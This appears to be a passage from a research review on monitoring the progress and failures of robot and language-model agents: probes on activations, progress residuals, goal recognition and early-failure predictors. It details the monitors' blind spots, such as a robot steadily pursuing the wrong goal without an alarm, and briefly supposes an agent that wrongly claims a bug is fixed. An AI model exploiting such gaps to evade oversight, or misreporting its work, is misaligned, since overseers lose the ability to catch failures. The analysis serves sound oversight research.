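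Acting on the score can also break the guarantee. In *Paraphrase Consensus*, one controller replanned more often when its score was high. With a threshold calibrated for 10% on the same set of tasks, the score exceeded the threshold at 15.6% of the ordinary policy's decisions and 33.3% of this controller's. The controller's rate was higher because it made extra decisions in the states that produced high scores. An overseer who steps in after an alarm also changes the rest of the run, so calibration runs without interventions may no longer match it.

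Even a valid guarantee covers only successful runs, so it doesn't determine how many failures the monitor will catch or how many alarms will be real. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor catches 80% of them, a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 8 real alarms and 50 false ones per 1,000 runs.

### What "task-agnostic" still requires

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their residual detector "task-agnostic" as long as the expected duration is known or easy to estimate. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes monitoring without "task-specific supervision". *STAIR* (2025) uses the successor distance to compare stages of a task without anyone having to define them. These methods avoid some manual work, but the overseer may still need a goal representation, a state encoder that covers the domain, an expected duration, and successful runs for calibration.

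| Method | Goal | State encoder | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive distance | A state or example | Trained on the domain | Starting distance, if the recorded agents worked like this one |
| Shortest-path distance | A state or example | Trained on the domain | From successful runs |
| Distance trained by ranking | A state or example | Trained on the domain | From successful runs, as the distance has no unit |
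| Probe on a policy's activations | The policy's own instruction | The policy itself | From successful runs |
| Vision-language model | A written description | A general-purpose model | A time limit |
| Timer | None | None | From successful runs, or a chosen limit |

The table leaves out calibration runs because every method needs them to guarantee a false-alarm rate. The vision-language model can work without them, but then its false-alarm rate is unknown. A probe doesn't need a separate goal representation or encoder, but the overseer needs access to the policy's activations.

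The expected duration and the calibration runs are the hardest to supply for a new task. A robot that fills the same box every day soon produces 99 successful runs, but a coding agent moving a company's database to a new system may do it only once. The overseer could use runs from similar tasks, but would have to judge what counts as similar, and the 5% guarantee would no longer apply.

### When the agent is heading somewhere else

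A high residual doesn't show whether the agent is stuck or working towards a different goal. *Goal recognition* infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, and one approach compares the distances to several candidate goals.

Suppose an agent starts 200 steps from the reference goal A and 150 steps from another possible goal, B. After 60 steps, it is 190 steps from A and 95 from B. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) divides the cost of the ideal route to each goal by the cost of the best route that includes the agent's actions so far. In steps, A scores 200/(60 + 190) = 0.80 and B scores 150/(60 + 95) = 0.97, so B fits the behaviour much better. If the expected duration equals the starting distance, the progress residual is 1/score − 1, which gives 0.25 for A and 0.03 for B. Under that assumption, goal recognition amounts to calculating the residual for every candidate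 goal.

To get probabilities, an observer can use the change in distance to each goal, as *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) and *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describe:

P(g) ∝ exp(−β[d(sₜ, g) − d(s₀, g)])

Here β reflects how efficiently the agent is likely to behave. If β = 0.05 and the goals start out equally likely, goal B has a probability of 90%. Both papers use route costs from a planner, and a learned distance could replace those costs.

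The probabilities always add up to 1, even if the agent's real goal isn't on the list. An agent that hasn't moved in 60 steps gets 50% for each goal, so the probabilities don't show that it is stuck. Its ratios are both low, at 0.77 for A and 0.71 for B, which could mean that the agent is stuck or that it is pursuing a goal nobody listed.

Several studies have replaced the planner with learned models. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns a separate value function for each candidate goal and tests the method in domains small enough to store every value in a table. *GRAIL* (2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each candidate goal, so an overseer would need demonstrations of every candidate, including the goals the agent isn't supposed to pursue.

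*General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) trains one goal-conditioned policy for all positions in a maze, so a new candidate goal needs no further training. A goal-conditioned distance would have the same advantage. The paper's preliminary results show how quickly the policy learned to reach goals, but not how accurately it recognised them. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) uses a generative model of movement to update the probability of each candidate goal as the agent moves.

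These comparisons are harder when the agent makes mistakes, since a detour on the way to A can look like a direct route to B. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the observed agent as a planner that looks only a limited way ahead and replans as it goes. Its method inferred goals accurately even when the agent backtracked or failed, and did better than methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infer goals by finding rewards that would explain the behaviour.

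A model may also recognize an agent's goal late. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the model that was most accurate at most stages picked the right goal in 14% of cases after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 59% after nine tenths. Its accuracy stayed below 50% until about four fifths of the way.

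## Can progress be read from a robot policy's activations?

A robot policy that follows written instructions already processes much of the information an overseer needs to judge its progress. If its activations contain an estimate of what fraction of the task remains, a small probe can read it without anyone training a separate distance network. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for this estimate in π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

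π0.5 has a vision encoder, an 18-layer language model that combines the images with the words of the instruction, and a smaller network that produces the movements. The first two come from PaliGemma, a general vision-language model. The tests used a version fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, and 500 demonstrations of each. Step t of a demonstration with T steps gets the label 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all image patches and words, then fitted a linear probe to the labels.

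### What the probe reads

Progress was easiest to read in the early layers of the vision encoder and the first few layers of the language model. A probe at the language model's first layer (layer 0) reached an R² of 0.95, meaning its predictions explained 95% of the variation in progress. Since the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error is about 0.06, or 13 steps in a run of 200.

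A flexible enough probe can fit almost anything, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels. Even the largest of these did far worse than probes trained on the true labels. They also fitted a linear probe to the raw observations from 50 runs of one task, with progress measured from 0 to 1. On new runs its average error was 12, compared with 0.10 for a probe on the activations. The policy's processing therefore makes progress much easier to read, though a small image network trained to predict progress might do as well.

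None of these controls compares the probe with a baseline that uses only the step number. However, π0.5 receives only images, the robot's own position and the instruction, so the probe can't copy the time from an input. It has to estimate the time from how the scene looks, so its output is roughly the average point at which similar scenes appeared in the demonstrations. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the label doesn't separate elapsed time from completion.

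Progress could be read from the activations of all four models compared: PaliGemma, π0.5 before and after fine-tuning, and an older policy called π0. The three robot policies gave much better readings than PaliGemma and were about equal to each other, so the improvement seems to come from general training on robot data, not from fine-tuning on the benchmark.

The probe transferred unevenly to new tasks. After training on one task, it had an average R² of about 0.05 on the others. With three training tasks, the average rose to about 0.37, then levelled off. The best set of eight tasks reached about 0.85, but some sets gave values below zero, which is worse than always predicting the mean. An overseer with a new task wouldn't know in advance whether their training set would transfer well to it.

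### Decodable, instruction-sensitive and used

A signal that a probe can find may not depend on the right inputs, and the policy may not act on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore define three properties:

- Progress is *weakly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it on ordinary runs.
- It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe still gives the right answer when an input that should affect progress changes, such as the instruction.
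- It is *steerable* if editing the activations to show more progress makes the policy act as it would further into the task.

The R² of 0.95 establishes only weak decodability. A stronger test replayed demonstrations with the same images but a different object in the instruction, so that "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate". A robot that has carried the pear most of the way has made little progress on moving the apple, but the layer-0 probe gave almost the same output for both instructions. The probe therefore tracks how far along a familiar movement is, whether or not the instruction called for that movement.

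The choice of layer may have made this result inevitable. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the input to the language model's first layer, before the words and images have affected each other. Changing one word would then shift the averaged activations by the same small amount whatever the images show. A linear probe at that layer could not detect a mismatch between the fruit in the gripper and the fruit in the instruction, even if deeper layers represent one.

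The next probe used layer 10. Its training data included the swapped instructions, always with the label 1, and training pushed the outputs for the original and swapped instructions further apart as the run went on. The new probe stayed near 1 under a swapped instruction and fell normally under the original one, but its R² was only 0.33. The drop in R² comes partly from the layer, which holds less readable information about progress than layer 0, and partly from the labels, which are a guess about progress on the other task. The same training produced no sensitivity to the instruction in layers 0 to 4. Sensitivity appeared at about layer 5, which fits the idea that the model first has to combine words and images.

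So the middle layers encode whether the scene matches the instruction, but it is less clear that they encode progress on the instructed task. Because every swapped example has the label 1, the probe could get the same result by combining an ordinary progress estimate with a mismatch detector.

The policy's behaviour did not reflect this information. When Bhardwaj and colleagues named a different fruit in the instruction for the fruit task, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. When they kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of two objects, it grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 attempts. This behaviour probably comes from the training data and is not a fixed property of π0.5, because *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* describes a set of tasks on which all of the model's success depended on the instruction.

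This combination is worrying for an overseer. The monitor in the same paper uses the layer-0 probe. Suppose the instruction is to fetch the apple, but the robot carries the pear to the plate on schedule. The probe's output falls smoothly to zero and the progress residual stays small, so the monitor raises no alarm.

The steering test edited the activations z along the probe's weights w:

z̃ = z + (Δ/‖w‖²) w

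The researchers used the smallest edit to the activations that changes the probe's output by Δ, with Δ set to 20% of the run, and applied it at layer 0. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable, but note that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of edit.

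A negative result was likely even for a policy that works well, because a robot should close its gripper when the pear is between its fingers, regardless of how much of the task it estimates is left. *Steerability* in this sense also tests only whether adding the signal changes behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) runs the opposite test for probes that predict actions, by removing the probe's direction from the activations. Doing the same for progress would show whether the policy depends on the signal.

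A monitor can work even if the policy doesn't use the progress signal. But in that case, the policy's training does little to keep the signal accurate in situations the demonstrations don't cover, which is where many failures happen.

### A monitor trained only on successes

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe as a failure monitor, using the progress residual as its score. They trained the probe on 300 successful demonstrations of six VLABench tasks and evaluated it on 600 of the policy's own runs, half of them failures. A person marked the step where each failed run went wrong, and all later steps counted as failed. The *episode* AUROC compares whole runs by their highest score, and the *state* AUROC compares individual steps.

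The table includes two versions of *SAFE*, which is trained on labelled failures as well as successes. One adds up its outputs over the run, and the other uses a network with memory. FAIL-Detect learns what the activations of successful runs look like and flags unusual ones. The last two columns give the share of failures caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Episode AUROC | State AUROC | Episode AUROC, new tasks | Caught by mid-run | Caught by the end |
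|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, running sum | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 37% | 72% |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | not given | not given |

The probe nearly matches SAFE on whole runs, although it was trained without any failures. It has about 2,000 parameters and takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a large model that estimates progress from video. The probe's score barely changes on new tasks, while FAIL-Detect's drops sharply, presumably because everything about a new task looks unusual.

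However, the probe caught no failures in the first quarter of a run and fewer than one in five by the middle, so it is not an early warning system. Even the middle may be late, because it is measured against the length of the failed run. If successes took 200 steps and failures ran to a limit of 400, a typical success would have finished by the middle of a failed run. Whether an alarm at that point is useful depends on what it triggers, so *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with their interventions. It restores saved states of the robot and measures the effort needed to complete the task from there.

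### How much of the score is a clock?

The residual contains a built-in timeout, but *Progress Probes P²* doesn't include a plain timer as a baseline. The good results on new tasks don't make up for this, since a timer given the expected duration would transfer just as well.

The probe caught 64% of the failures in the table. If every failed run had lasted longer than 95% of the successes, a timer with the same false-alarm rate would have caught all of them by the end. So either more than a third of the failed runs were no longer than the slowest successes, or a timer would have caught more failures than the probe. In the first case, run length inflated the episode AUROC less than it might have. The published figures don't show which is true.

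The state AUROC has a related problem, even when all runs are equally long. Steps count as failed only after the failure happens, so they tend to be late in the run. Suppose every run lasts 200 steps, half of the runs fail, and every failure happens at step 100. Two thirds of the good steps would then come from the first half of a run and every failed step from the second half, so a monitor that outputs only the step number would get a state AUROC of 0.83, higher than the probe's 0.788.

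*SAFE* removes the effect of run length in its main comparison on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark in which successful runs end early, by scoring every run at the length of the shortest run of the same task. In its other tests, all runs of a task have the same length. Under these conditions, the running-sum version had an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real robot, no method got above 0.64 on new tasks. These scores are all much lower than the 0.896 that SAFE reached on new tasks in the table. The policies and tasks differ, so run length may not explain the whole gap, but the progress probe has yet to pass the same test.

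Some of the signal also doesn't depend on robot experience. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, which was never trained to produce robot actions. On the policy's successful runs, the probe had an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for π0.5. As a failure monitor, it reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in this experiment. Part of the 0.88 could again come from the clock in the residual, which is the same for both models.

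### Spilled coffee beans

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested six tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 runs per task, half of them failures. The state AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.92 on four tasks and 0.66 on moving an open bag of coffee. It was 0.26 on pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any, so steps after a spill usually looked more on schedule than good steps.

The paper's explanation for the 0.26 is that spills happen by chance even when the robot moves normally, and that they cover only a small part of the image. The activations may therefore hardly change. But a monitor that can't detect spills should score around 0.5, so this doesn't explain why the score is lower. It may be lower because the residual falls towards the end of every pouring run, successful or not, and the failed steps are mostly late ones. Chance could also play a part, since there were only ten failed runs,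 each with many similar steps. When the probe was trained only on other tasks, it scored 0.84 on pouring, so the 0.26 may not be a stable property of the method.

Even a perfect estimate of the time remaining could miss this failure, because the arm keeps pouring after the beans hit the table and finishes the movement on time.

The paper reports an overall hardware AUROC of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of any method. The plain average of the probe's six task scores is 0.72, so the overall figure probably weights the tasks unequally. FAIL-Detect has the highest plain average, at 0.76. The probe's lead is clearer on tasks left out of training, where it averages 0.81, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect.

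### What labelled failures add

*SAFE* needs only one label per run, success or failure. During training, it raises the scores at all steps of a failed run and lowers them at all steps of a successful one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* argues that this mislabels much of the data. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE learns to treat the good grasp as a sign of failure.

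Its alternative also uses one label per run, but requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. A second rule finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after the rise above the average before it. The resulting alarms came close to the moments people had marked as the start of the failure. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly, was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than with the best earlier classifier.

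Labelled failures help most when new failures resemble them. In their first paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues corrupted the camera images partway through a run with noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches. When SAFE was trained on two of these corruptions and tested on the other two, its running-sum version had an episode AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.960 for the residual, which was trained on none of them. On new tasks with corruptions included in its training, SAFE scored 0.917 and the residual 0.851.

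In this test, the residual may have been detecting the blur's direct effect on the probe's output rather than stalled robots. Its AUROC for blurred images was 0.994 at individual decisions, although a stall should take time to build up in the score. Such a signal would be useful for detecting a dirty lens but not very useful for measuring progress.

A monitor can also work without examples of failure or an expected duration. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the policy's last-layer activations lie from those on its training data, and how much successive plans disagree. It keeps the alarm thresholds constant over time because run length can vary greatly, as it did in the paper's drawer task. Neither measure works best everywhere, but an alarm that responds to either one did well on most of the real-robot tasks. Such a monitor flags unusual or erratic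 behaviour, so it could miss a robot that steadily does the wrong thing.

### Following phases instead of one number

A reading of "60% remaining" doesn't show an overseer what has gone wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the phases of the task and the robot's next decisions. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Each direction, or *feature*, can get a name from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name is accepted only if it is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including on runs not used to choose it.

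The monitor records which named features are active, how often each was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on and off. A weighted sum of these records gives a failure score. Learning the weights requires labelled failures, as with SAFE, but the sum can be split exactly into contributions from each named feature. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the policy tried to close the gripper five times. Much of the score came from the decision to close the gripper, and no feature for a grasped bowl ever became active.

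In simulation with π0.5, the feature monitor had an episode AUROC of 0.991, about the same as the 0.988 of a monitor that used the full activations. It caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, while the full-activation monitor caught 95% with 6%. Ahmed and colleagues also compared the feature monitor with a timer, a comparison that is missing for the progress probe. The timer went off once a run had lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones. Its median delay after the start of a failure was 158 steps, compared with 10 for the feature monitor. With OpenVLA, another robot policy, the delays were 49 to 148 steps for the timer and 17 to 28 for the feature monitor.

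However, a deadline partly defines the start of the failure. The start is the last time the robot dropped the object or the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached the phase that this run never reached, whichever came first. An overseer who could see the phases directly could do about as well by setting a timer for each one. The features are useful because they indicate the phase without a simulator or a person to label it.

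Results were weaker in harder tests. On two tasks with another policy, the researchers scored only the opening frames so that run length could not raise the score, and the AUROC was 0.58 on one task and 0.72 on the other. On a real robot, the main monitor reached 0.70 and 0.60, but there were too few runs to rule out chance. The operator had also stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little failing behavior to detect. The explanations were unreliable too. A language model that turned the feature records into a diagnosis named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and about a third of π0.5 cases.

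In OpenVLA, holding one named feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motions. In π0.5, the feature for moving along +x had the opposite effect, cutting the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ordinary probes trained to predict the same movement also pointed the wrong way. A direction that predicts a quantity well can thus be a poor guide to how the policy uses that quantity. For this reason, the failed attempt to steer progress doesn't rule out that π0.5 uses progress in some other form.

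## Can progress be read in language-model agents?

A robot's camera usually shows most of what its next movements depend on. A language-model agent instead works from a growing text that contains the task, the agent's own commands and the computer's replies. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as having a real state that the agent never sees. The agent gets only text about that state and uses the history of the run as a substitute for it.

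Distances are hard to learn from histories. A history gets longer with every step, so none occurs twice in a run, and two runs rarely share more than their beginning. Methods that combine parts of different runs need those runs to pass through the same state, but two coding agents can end with identical disk contents and almost entirely different logs, or with identical logs and different disk contents. The length of a history also reveals how much time has passed, which the robot policy π0.5 had to infer from its camera images.

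Jiang and colleagues make situations repeat by describing progress as a stage in words, such as "find the milk". The stage stays the same until the agent completes it, so ten failed searches of the kitchen count as one stage. Since the stage alone isn't enough to choose an action, the agent also keeps a list of what it has tried in that stage and a few observations it may need later. Over eight text environments, the agent completed 81.0% of tasks, and the average run fell from 13.0 steps to 9.5. An overseer could read such stages easily, but they have no unit, since one stage may take a minute and the next a day.

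Goals are also harder to represent. Contrastive training uses states that the run later reached as goals, but an instruction such as "fix the login bug" is not a state. *PRTS* (2026) adapts the method to goals in words, though for robots. Every state in a run then has the same goal, the instruction, so ordinary matching would teach the network only which runs go with which instructions. PRTS therefore gives the state at step t of a run with T steps the weight γᵀ⁻ᵗ, so that states near the end count most. The network learns about timing mainly by finding states for a given instruction, because late states should get higher scores than early ones in that task. It learns little about timing from the reverse task, finding the instruction for a given state, because there the weight changes how much each example matters but not which instruction is correct.

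This idea doesn't seem to require a robot, but a brief search of papers from 2025 onward found no contrastive or quasimetric distance trained on text or tool-use runs. The nearest evidence comes from probes for response length, predictors of success and failure, and models prompted to judge progress.

### How much text is left

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to test whether the probes could predict how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model had left to write. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the probe's average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 tokens for always guessing the median.

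Much of this information is available before the model writes anything. Another probe estimated the length of the whole answer from the activations at the end of the question. Counting down from that estimate, one token at a time, gave an error of 44.0 tokens. This countdown is a timer set separately for each question, and using the activations at every token reduced the error by only 7 tokens. Across all models and datasets, the improvement exceeded one token in 13 of 20 cases. There was no improvement for Llama on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

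Even the estimate from the question is partly superficial. A regression on the question's length and vocabulary achieved about half of that estimate's improvement over constant guessing. The probes also don't always transfer. A Llama probe trained on long reasoning problems had an error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, much worse than a constant guess.

The probe's estimate of the tokens remaining can rise as well as fall. At the word "Wait", which models often write when they begin to take back what they have just written, the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at comparable positions it fell by 0.7. This result comes from a different model, Qwen3-4B, because Llama never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 answers. An overseer would want the estimate to rise when an agent discovers a mistake. But the comparison didn't control for the word itself, so the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends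 to come before more text. In that case, searching the output for "Wait" would work as well. The size of the rise is also unreliable. In one example chosen by Merzouk and colleagues, the estimate went from 71 tokens to 277 when about 800 remained.

Adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations at one layer lengthened the average answer from 227 tokens to 283, and subtracting it shortened the answer to 155. Trying to steer π0.5 along its progress direction had no such effect. Merzouk and colleagues didn't try random directions of the same size on Llama, though, so the change in length may not be specific to the probe's direction. They also didn't measure whether the longer and shorter answers were still correct, and they point out that the model may not use the estimate when nobody edits its activations.

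### Position in a chain of reasoning

For a progress bar, the share completed is more useful than the number of tokens left. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) tried to predict this share in three small models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to tell which part a token came from. The best probe for each model was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 25% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which was excluded from the training data.

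They then fine-tuned the models to write a percentage at intervals as they reasoned. The best version, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, had an average error of 16.1 percentage points on maths problems. If the reports are spread evenly through the reasoning, writing "50%" every time would give an average error of about 25 points. The other two models did worse than this baseline, with errors of at least 28 points.

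Qwen3-4B also did better on maths than simple formulas that divide the current position by a typical length. But on a set of logic and spatial puzzles, such formulas often beat the models' own reports, so some of the apparent progress tracking may be knowledge of how long answers usually are.

Some error is unavoidable because the same partial reasoning can continue in different ways. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this variation by sampling eight continuations from each of 3,000 starting points. With the original Qwen3-4B, the true percentage differed from the average of the eight by only 2.7 points. Chance therefore explains little of the 16-point error, and a better estimator should be possible.

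### Remaining text is not remaining work

Both studies measure the hitting time of the end of the response, not of the goal. An agent that is about to give up, or to claim wrongly that it has fixed a bug, may have only twenty tokens left to write and no chance of fixing the bug. The number of tokens left can also understate the time left, because a ten-token command can start a build that runs for six hours. A percentage doesn't measure progress toward the goal either, because all finished reasoning ends at 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

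The training data also leave out any answer that hadn't finished after 1,024 tokens, which Merzouk and colleagues excluded because its true length was unknown. On the set of long reasoning problems, this removed 31% of Llama's test answers and 37.5% of its training answers. The exclusion makes sense for fitting a probe, but it leaves no training examples of an agent stuck in a loop, which an overseer particularly wants to catch.

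### The chance of success from here

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, come closest to a reachability estimate. They studied agents built on Llama-2-7B in two text simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). They scored each step from the results of letting the agent continue from it several times, which estimates the chance of reaching the goal under the agent's own policy. They used a conformal method to turn the scores into "success" and "failure" labels, then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's activations.

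In one run, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It searched the shelves sensibly, then tried to use a drawer that didn't exist, and the run failed. Scores for individual steps can distinguish the sensible search from the later mistake.

Estimating the scores takes a lot of compute and requires restoring the environment to an earlier moment. This is possible in a simulation, but some real actions, such as a coding agent's email to a customer, can't be undone. The scores are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

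Kaur and colleagues report that the probes were highly accurate at different steps and layers, and on unfamiliar tasks. These results don't establish what the probes detect. If some chores are much easier than others, a probe can do well by identifying the chore, without picking up any information about how the run is going.

### A predictor that never looks at the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. It starts with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs themselves and gives every run of the easy task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a failure risk of 0.9.

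The AUROC compares each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes (100 pairs) and counts a tie as half right.

| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |

The *pooled* AUROC, over all the pairs, is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The *within-task* AUROC is 0.50, because it uses only pairs from the same task, and those are all ties. An overseer watching an attempt at the hard task would learn from this predictor that the task is hard, but not whether this attempt is one of the nine that fail.

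In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task,

pooled AUROC = w · (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) · (AUROC between tasks).

In the example, w is 0.18. With hundreds of tasks, w is close to zero because nearly all pairs join runs of different tasks. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w was at most 0.00068. Improving from chance to perfect performance on same-task pairs would therefore raise the pooled figure through those pairs by at most 0.0003, too little to notice.

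The largest collection holds 80,036 attempts at programming tasks by agents using three Llama-3 models. The table compares a predictor trained on features of the run so far, such as error messages and repetition, with one that uses only how often the same model failed at the same task. For this collection, "within-task" means both the task and the model are the same.

| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
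|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor that ignores the run scores best by far on the usual measure. Pooled scores reported for published monitors of language-model agents range from 0.85 to 0.94, which predictions based on failure rates alone can match.

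A progress residual could benefit in the same way. Hard tasks tend to take longer and fail more often. If the expected duration is an average over many different tasks, hard tasks will look behind schedule, and the residual will get a good pooled score even if it can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. Dividing by the distance at the start of each run should remove some of this effect, but only a comparison within tasks would show how much.

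### What early monitors can tell

The signal in the table grows as a run goes on. The loss of short runs doesn't fully explain this, because in a fixed group of runs that all reached ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. But in 67,074 runs by a stronger agent, the AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from the second turn to the twentieth.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors built by other researchers. *EarlyEval* reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the stronger agent's runs before the agent had done anything, when the monitor could judge only the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52. A rebuilt version of *Automata*, which summarises a run as a sequence of activities, matched the original's published pooled score on complete runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507.

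Linear probes on the models' activations did no better at predicting a run's outcome. Two open models attempted each of the same 500 programming tasks ten times, and probes on the first few turns had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513, where chance is 0.5. The same activations could be used to predict the length of the run so far almost perfectly, with an R² of up to 0.98, and in some cases to identify the software project without error. The probes also found an artificial outcome signal when the researchers planted one, so the method was working. For one of the models, the data were precise enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

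Kaur and colleagues' more positive results do not necessarily conflict with this. Their probes use steps throughout a run and predict the estimated chance of success at each step, while the probes above use at most the first ten turns and predict the final outcome. Their agent is also much weaker, which may make its failures easier to predict. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were harder to predict for more capable agents, with a correlation of −0.66 between capability and within-task AUROC. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.83, and the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. The models differ in other ways too, but if the pattern holds, results from small or old models will overstate how well a monitor would work on current ones.

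None of these predictors estimates how far the agent still has to go, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe one system, *FailFast–RestartSmart*, that uses some information of this kind. It learns partly from how many tests the agent's code passes along the way. Its training also compares successes and failures on the same task, so that the monitor can't rely on how hard the task is. The system raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, and it cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

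### When confidence becomes informative

The within-task results change how to read the AUROCs for stated confidence in *Last Step Matters* (0.85 at the end of a run, at most 0.60 halfway), because those AUROCs pool different tasks. The halfway point also depends on the run's final length, which is unknown during the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that this dependence affects scores. Automata scored 0.63 when given the first quarter of each run, but 0.57 when given a similar, fixed number of turns. The final length alone scored 0.61.

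Both problems would tend to make the signal look better than it is, so the conclusion that confidence is of little use halfway through probably stands. One part of *Last Step Matters* comes close to a within-task test. It splits the questions into hard, medium and easy by how many of eight attempts succeeded, and looks at confidence around the last time the agent changed its line of search. In all three groups, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 one step before the change, and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. So confidence does seem to contain information about the particular run once the agent has settled on an approach, but an overseer would have difficulty knowing which change of approach is the last.

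On command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78. The proposed explanation is that commands make lasting changes, so agents change direction less often and early doubts stay relevant. Agents changed direction in half of these runs, compared with 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. This explanation is plausible, but the 89 command-line tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which alone would raise a pooled AUROC.

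The same caution applies to an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent for repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the second model's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. But repeated failed searches may mean that the agent is stuck or only that its question is hard.

### How good an early alarm has to be

Whether a weak signal is worth acting on depends on the consequences of a mistake. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined one case, solving as many tasks as possible with a fixed number of tokens, by replaying recorded runs under different policies. One policy chose which task to attempt next based on how many tokens each task took and how often another model had solved it. Adding a monitor that could stop a run after five turns didn't help. With the monitor, the policy solved an average of 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks out of 250, a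 difference within the margin of error.

They then simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC to find when stopping early would help. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the monitor needed an AUROC of about 0.84, and with 5 million it needed about 0.93. Real early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. On the stronger agent's runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. The requirement is probably so high because the policy has already picked tasks that the agent is likely to solve, so stopping a run risks losing a solution to save the rest of that run's tokens.

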